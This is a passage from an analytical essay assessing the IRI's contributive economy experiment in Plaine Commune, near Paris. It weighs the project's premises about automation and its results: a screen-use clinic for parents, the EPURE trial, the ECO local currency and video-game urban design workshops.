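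The fund has a clear justification, since companies that use a common stock of knowledge would help to renew it. It could pay for some jobs in the contributive model, such as those of journalists who assess videos. But as Alombert described it, the fund would not pay for the mechanic's months in the workshop.

### Have the premises held?

The IRI's forecast that France would lose three million jobs within ten years came from the consultancy Roland Berger, which published it in 2014 for the period to 2025. French unemployment fell from above 10 per cent in 2014 to below 8 per cent in 2025, and the number of employees grew by well over a million. Subsidised apprenticeships explain part of that growth, and the total could have risen even if many jobs disappeared and others replaced them. Even so, the predicted general shortage of jobs had not arrived by 2025. Stiegler later cited the OECD for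 the claim that automation would eliminate at least 14 per cent of jobs, but the OECD had estimated the share at high risk of automation, not the share that would disappear.

The model also depends on automation saving labour time overall. French output per worker was lower in 2023 than in 2019, so there was no overall saving to redistribute in those years, though more capable AI may still produce one.

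The claim that machines could not take over work based on knowledge has held up less well. Alombert argues in her chapter that an employer can automate a job by writing down its rules and putting them into an algorithm, but cannot automate knowledge this way because it changes its own rules. But machine learning finds patterns in examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. Free software was one of Landau's two models for the contributive income, and AI agents now write and revise large programs. Alombert had used mathematics as an example of knowledge that transforms itself, and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture also changed what mathematicians believed. Landau had been more cautious in the same report, allowing that algorithms might take over product design.

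Alombert nevertheless maintained in 2026 that interpretation and decision cannot be automated. This is defensible if it means that residents must make some decisions themselves, because even software that can design a public square cannot consent to the design on their behalf. The need for consent is a reason to involve people in decisions, but it doesn't give employers a reason to hire them.

As AI does more knowledge work, there is more reason to pay people to keep abilities they would otherwise lose, but fewer employers will need them for the 507 hours of work required to renew their income. The government might then have to fund jobs mainly so that people could reach 507 hours. If it dropped the hours requirement instead, the scheme would be much closer to a basic income.

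### Unpaid contributors and local approval

In *En attendant les robots. Enquête sur le travail du clic* (2019), the sociologist Antonio Casilli counts social network use as labour, alongside services ordered through apps and online microtasks. On this view, volunteers who compare videos or annotate films are working without pay. Landau concedes much of this for free software. Its founders did not address how contributors would earn a living, and companies such as IBM and Google built profitable businesses on shared code. He also warns that companies can shift work to their customers, as IKEA does with furniture assembly, and call it contribution.

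The contributive income would pay people for a period of learning rather than for each comment or rating, so they would have no reason to produce as many as possible. But a Wikipedia editor outside the scheme would still receive nothing when an AI company used their articles. The fund that Alombert and Giraud propose could support Wikipedia without paying its editors individually, which may suit volunteers who do not want editing to become a job.

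Another worry is that local assemblies would have power over how people live, because they would decide which jobs renew people's income. Alombert already favours home cooking and restraint with smartphones in her examples, and an organisation that taught otherwise might not win approval. Local firms and associations with time to attend meetings could also vote for their own projects. The plan offers some protection, since assemblies would judge organisations rather than individuals and would have to argue their decisions in public. Rights of appeal and rules against voting on one's own project would also help.

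The artists' scheme is less intrusive, since a dancer's hours count without anyone having to approve the choreography. A contributive scheme could likewise accept any employer that met general standards on training and autonomy. The district would then have less control over what people learned and would have to pay for some activities that most residents considered useless.

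## What was tried in Plaine Commune

Plaine Commune, where the IRI set out to test the contributive economy, is a group of municipalities on the northern edge of Paris with more than 400,000 residents. In 2016 it had nine members: Saint-Denis, Aubervilliers, La Courneuve, Saint-Ouen, Stains, Épinay-sur-Seine, Villetaneuse, Pierrefitte-sur-Seine and L'Île-Saint-Denis. Heavy industry had largely gone by the 1980s. Companies built offices there after the Stade de France opened in 1998, but few of the jobs went to local people. Francis Dubrac, who ran a roadworks firm in Saint-Denis, estimated that residents had taken about 6,000 of roughly 60,000 jobs over ten years, and said that people without qualifications had not benefited.

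Dubrac gave one of the 16 interviews that Alombert and six colleagues held between February and June 2016. They met six heads of associations, four local officials, two councillors, two sociologists, one company director and a collective of architects, according to Raphaële Javary's *Synthèse de l'enquête préparatoire* (2016). None was interviewed as an unemployed resident. The interviewers began by explaining the project and its distinction between work and employment, so Dubrac's agreement with that distinction is weak evidence of local demand.

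Sylvie Saget, who directed a support centre for new businesses, said that about a hundred people came to her wanting to open a restaurant or catering business and only about ten managed it. The others could not afford a kitchen that met hygiene rules, and she suggested that several of them share one. They needed a kitchen more than training, and a contributive income would not have provided one.

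### The plan of 2016

On 5 May 2016, while the interviews were still going on, three ministers wrote to Patrick Braouezec, the president of Plaine Commune, asking him to run a pilot experiment with the IRI and the Maison des sciences de l'homme Paris Nord, a research centre in Saint-Denis. One of the ministers was Emmanuel Macron, then in charge of the economy. In November, the centre began hosting a research team called the "chair of contributive research".

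The programme was to last ten years. The IRI set out three aims for it in its *Rapport d'activités 2016*. Local people would learn enough about digital technology to tell companies what services they wanted. The district would try out a contributive income. Orange and the software company Dassault Systèmes would help design a web platform for debate.

The research ministry paid the first researchers, and the charity Fondation de France supported the interviews and workshops. Orange and Dassault Systèmes made four-year commitments. Two banks, the public Caisse des Dépôts and the commercial Société Générale, also gave support. The IRI still had too little money for the doctoral theses it had wanted to launch. Dubrac had said in his interview that even twenty doctoral students would be too few for such a problem. The IRI hired five researchers for ten months.

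Some people objected that residents of Seine-Saint-Denis, the département that includes Plaine Commune, were less used to digital technology than people elsewhere in France. The IRI answered that this could be an advantage, because dependence on the technology is hard to undo. Yet the IRI was already planning a workshop for families whose small children spent too long in front of screens.

Alombert helped to plan that workshop. In 2018 she belonged to three groups, on digital technology in the city, on capacitation, and on work, care and food. The third group drew up the plan for a "contributive clinic". Others ran the clinic, chiefly the child psychiatrist Marie-Claude Bossière and the theoretical biologist Maël Montévil. Alombert's part in the programme ended in 2020, and the IRI does not list her among its staff or advisers for 2025.

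### How contributive research works

The IRI's method, contributive research, comes from action research, which the psychologist Kurt Lewin developed in the United States in the 1940s. Action researchers help to change a situation and study what happens. In contributive research, residents also become researchers, and the team publishes its work as it goes along so that residents can criticise it.

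The IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2025* describes four steps. The first is a field survey, in which researchers ask residents, associations, firms and officials what problems they face and what they already know how to do. The researchers also offer their own theories, because they want a discussion and not only a collection of opinions.

The second step is a capacitation workshop. One or two committed local people form a pilot group with the researchers, define the problem more precisely and recruit others whose knowledge they need. The members then compare what they know. For example, a parent may know when a child asks for the phone, and a psychiatrist may know how attention develops at that age.

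When the workshop has made enough progress, its members write a scenario that adapts the contributive model's cycle of learning and employment to their subject. Finally, a local body debates indicators of the knowledge gained, and the group checks the scenario against these indicators before adopting it.

Measurement comes too late in this sequence. Without a record of conditions before the workshop, it is hard to tell what the workshop changed.

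### The contributive clinic

The Pierre-Sémard centre in Saint-Denis is one of France's public health centres for mothers and young children. Bossière, who practised in the département, brought the problem of screens to the IRI herself. The workshop began in 2017 and was based at the centre from 2018.

The IRI's 2018 report set out the first plan for the paid mothers' groups that Alombert gives as an example. The IRI wanted the groups to cover cooking and housing as well as children's use of screens.

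The medical claims behind the plan were too strong. The IRI wrote of attention disorders, screen addiction and "autistic symptoms" spreading as devices entered homes, and cited an opinion article in *Le Monde* by about ten health workers. It later cited ELFE, a French study that follows children from birth, in which children with more screen time at the age of two had more problems with sleep, learning and attention at three and five and a half. This is better evidence, but a correlation does not prove that screens caused the problems. Exhausted parents may rely more on screens and also have less time to talk to their children, and parents may give the phone more often to a child who is hard to calm. The clinic can do useful work without the claim about autism, since many parents want help with screens.

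An article in Revue Politique et Parlementaire, written from the project's point of view, describes how the work continued through staff departures, strikes and the Covid lockdowns. It also shows that the team invited residents to join only after it had worked on the theory. This order fits poorly with the idea that residents help to define the problem.

The clinic borrows from mutual-help groups and from institutional psychotherapy, a French tradition in which patients help run the institution that treats them. Parents, staff and researchers discuss how they use screens themselves and what a family could do instead. In 2025 they met 14 times for these discussions and held six seminars on subjects such as frustration, play and addiction. They began with children under six but came to think they had to consider the whole family, because a child who spends too much time watching screens usually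 lives with other people who do the same.

One public result is a guide for parents, *Bien grandir dans un monde d'écrans* (2024), from the Ville de Saint-Denis. Parents, the town's early-childhood staff and researchers wrote it together. They first acknowledge that screens offer information, communication and entertainment, then warn parents not to believe that devices teach babies a great deal from birth. In 2025, the group was still writing a book about its findings.

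### A course for parents and professionals

In 2022 the IRI and the town turned the clinic's method into a course called *Raisonnons nos écrans*, roughly "Let's be sensible about our screens". MILDECA, the government's mission against drugs and addictive behaviour, paid for it. Each group met for nine half-days. The course introduces the *pharmakon* and then covers how apps hold attention, how small children develop, and why parents deny the problem or feel guilty about it. Participants examine their own habits using techniques from psychodrama, a group therapy in which people act out situations. Towards the end they discuss what could replace the screens.

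Six groups, totalling 55 professionals and 34 parents, had taken the course by June 2025, when the public funding ended. Before the course, 65 per cent of the health professionals and 80 per cent of the families said they did not know enough to deal with the subject. Afterwards, 90 per cent of all participants said they were sufficiently equipped. Participants also reported less screen time and more consistent rules at home, and professionals said they raised the subject more often with families.

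These figures, like nearly all those on the programme's results, come from the IRI, which ran the course and relied on grants. They show that participants felt better informed, but not that children watched less, because the IRI used self-reports and did not compare these families with others.

The association that came out of the course is firmer evidence of a lasting effect. Some of the parents became "ambassadors" who run workshops for other parents, and they formed En Veille, whose name means "on standby" and also suggests keeping watch. The IRI dates its creation to July 2024 in one passage and to 2025 in another. It held a general assembly at the L'Écran cinema in Saint-Denis on 19 June 2025. The association has separate sections for parents, professionals and researchers, and planned to add one for children and teenagers by the end of 2026. Its members speak in schools, libraries and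 health centres in French, Arabic and English. This is close to the mutual support among mothers proposed in the 2018 plan, under which the mothers would also have been paid.

The IRI sees further support for its work in a July 2025 French rule that bans screens for children under three in nurseries and other childcare settings. The rule shows that the government shares the IRI's concern, but it isn't evidence that group discussions change what happens at home.

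### A test with a comparison group

A project called EPURE could provide that evidence. General practitioners, the town and its Delafontaine hospital lead it, with the IRI and En Veille as partners. They plan to recruit 290 families with a child under three who spends too long in front of screens. Parents will watch a video and then attend two small workshops led by parent ambassadors.

According to a trial registration reproduced by Syfrah, a second group of families will receive only the usual advice. The researchers will check results after two and six months with a questionnaire called SCREEN. Families for whom the advice has not worked after two months will move into the programme.

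This is fair to the families, but it complicates the comparison at six months. The advice group will by then contain only families for whom advice was enough, so advice will look more effective than it was. The results at two months will be easier to interpret. Parents who have just attended two sessions about screens may also understate how much their child uses them. In December 2025 the partners were still finishing the script of the video.

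### Street mechanics, cooks and a local currency

Laure Péronnin and Marion Lugagne Delpon, from the business school HEC, studied street cooking and street car repair for the IRI's 2018 report. They found that street mechanics worked mainly in Stains and Aubervilliers, on small repairs that ordinary garages did not offer or priced too high. Residents complained about oil on the ground but admitted the service was useful. The work was often undeclared, and some of the parts were of doubtful origin. In Roubaix, in northern France, an association had helped some street mechanics open a non-profit garage. One mechanic from Plaine Commune came to speak at a workshop in December 2017. By 2025, car repair, Alombert's own example of capacitation, was no longer on the IRI's list of projects.

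The work on cooking lasted longer. In Saint-Denis, the association Taf et Maffé had already replaced the informal kitchens of migrant workers' hostels with a professional restaurant that offered 16 jobs to people returning to work. The IRI later started "contributive kitchens", where neighbours cook large quantities together and take the food home. In 22 sessions from January 2024, 128 people made nearly 1,000 portions, which cost between €0.70 and €2 each.

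The kitchens became part of ECO, a project built around a local currency that residents could spend with member shops and associations. ECO attracted 650 individual and 105 professional members and put almost 27,000 écos into circulation. On average there were 50 transactions a week, worth 10.75 écos each. That makes about 540 écos a week, less than one per individual member. At this rate, each éco would change hands about once a year.

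The IRI also says the kitchens brought 8,000 écos to local suppliers. A thousand portions at €2 come to only €2,000, so if an éco was worth a euro, as is usual for French local currencies, the kitchens must have had a subsidy or bought other things as well.

The programme made its first payments for contribution through ECO. A fund supported by the Fondation de France gave people 5 écos for joining a series of kitchen sessions, 7 for helping to collect litter and 10 for having an appliance repaired. ECO was closer to a shop's loyalty scheme than to a contributive income, because it rewarded single acts from a list somebody else had written, whereas a contributive income would pay for months of learning.

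The project depended on money from Solideo, the public body that built venues for the 2024 Olympics, and ended when that money stopped. A court ordered the liquidation of the ECO committee on 18 December 2025. The IRI concluded that it should have spent less on the currency and more on the workshops.

In autumn 2025 the IRI's seminar on money turned to national sources of funding. One session, with Rodrigo Arenas, examined a tax on financial transactions. Arenas, a member of parliament, had taken part in the programme's first workshops as head of a parents' federation. At another session, the economist Jézabel Couppey-Soubeyran discussed "voluntary money", which a central bank would create and grant to useful projects that make no profit. Either measure could fund far more than a local currency could, but the decision to introduce it would be made well outside the district.

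### Designing a neighbourhood in a video game

The IRI's urban design workshops use Luanti, a free program similar to Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. Participants first choose pictures of imaginary places they like, from films, comics or games, and explain their choices. They then lay out their ideas on an aerial photograph of the neighbourhood, using small symbols for different uses of the space. After discussing the options, they build a model in Luanti and take residents and planners on a virtual tour of it. Finally, a group picks the ideas that could go into the real project, given its technical limits and budget.

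Secondary-school pupils in La Courneuve proposed a "park of cultures" and ways to make the area more welcoming to women. In 2025 pupils in Clichy-sous-Bois, which is in the same département but outside Plaine Commune, worked on a rainwater basin. The game lets teenagers show planners what they mean without learning to draw plans, which is an advantage over an ordinary public meeting. The IRI does not report that any of their proposals have been built, so it is unclear how much influence the pupils have.

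In a grant application, the IRI also proposed software to summarise how players interact, including what they build, what they destroy and what skills they learn. A class could use the summaries to discuss how it worked together. The software would also record children's behaviour, which Alombert objects to when commercial platforms do it. The pupils should at least be able to see the data and have it deleted.

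The workshops have been more successful than ECO at finding new funding. In early 2026 the European Union's Erasmus+ programme accepted CiviLuanti, a project that will extend the workshops with partners in Albania, Finland and Croatia.

### A clinic for distress at work

In 2025 the IRI began to plan a "clinic of AIs", which would apply the contributive clinic's method to people whose work AI has changed. Participants would talk in groups and individual interviews, starting from a question about what AI has changed for them. Researchers and participants would then draw up recommendations for the workplace. The IRI wrote a white paper and a manifesto, and planned the first workshops for the second half of 2026 while it looked for funding.

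The plan assumes that much of this suffering is hidden. The IRI writes of silent consent and of an anaesthesia that keeps people from feeling a latent pain. Some workers may well need time to describe what they have lost. But the assumption is hard to test, because a translator's complaints about AI confirm it and a lack of complaints may be taken as a sign of anaesthesia. The organisers would learn more if they also accepted it when workers said that they had lost little or that their jobs had improved.

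### Results against the aims

Nobody had received a contributive income by the end of 2025. The IRI still described it as something that parents in the clinic should receive under a future experimental law. Without such a law, it expected to have to pay participants through employment contracts with social contributions, although the income was meant to pay for work outside employment. The French Parliament passed an experimental law of this kind in 2016 for Territoires zéro chômeur de longue durée, a scheme in which local organisations give permanent jobs to long-term unemployed people.

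The debate platform was not built either. In 2016 the IRI's engineers worked on two tools for the researchers themselves, one for taking notes linked to seminar recordings and one for annotating texts. In 2025 the IRI was still explaining how a network for debate between groups should work. Luanti gives residents a digital place to discuss plans, but only for one site at a time.

The programme came closer to its aim of giving local people more say over digital technology. Parents in Saint-Denis helped write a guide, teach other parents and design a medical study. None of this achieved the original ambition of giving the district influence over the companies that make the apps. The number of participants was also small for a programme whose organisers hoped eventually to involve every resident.

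Stiegler died in August 2020, and the effect of his death is difficult to separate from that of other changes at about the same time. Braouezec lost the presidency of Plaine Commune that summer, and the first commitments from Orange and Dassault Systèmes had been for four years. Vincent Puig, who had worked on the platform, now presides over the IRI. Under him the programme has relied on separate grants for parenting, food and urban design, and the contributive income has become a distant goal. The practical projects grew in this period, with the screen course, the contributive kitchens and En Veille all starting after 2020.

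Outside researchers at LEPS, a laboratory at Université Paris 13, carried out a sociological analysis of ContribAlim, a digital recipe tool tried in the contributive kitchens, but the IRI does not give the findings. The EPURE study will provide more evidence on whether the parents' workshops change behaviour, although the IRI and En Veille helped to design it. Neither study can test the contributive economy as a whole, because no one has yet received the income at its centre.
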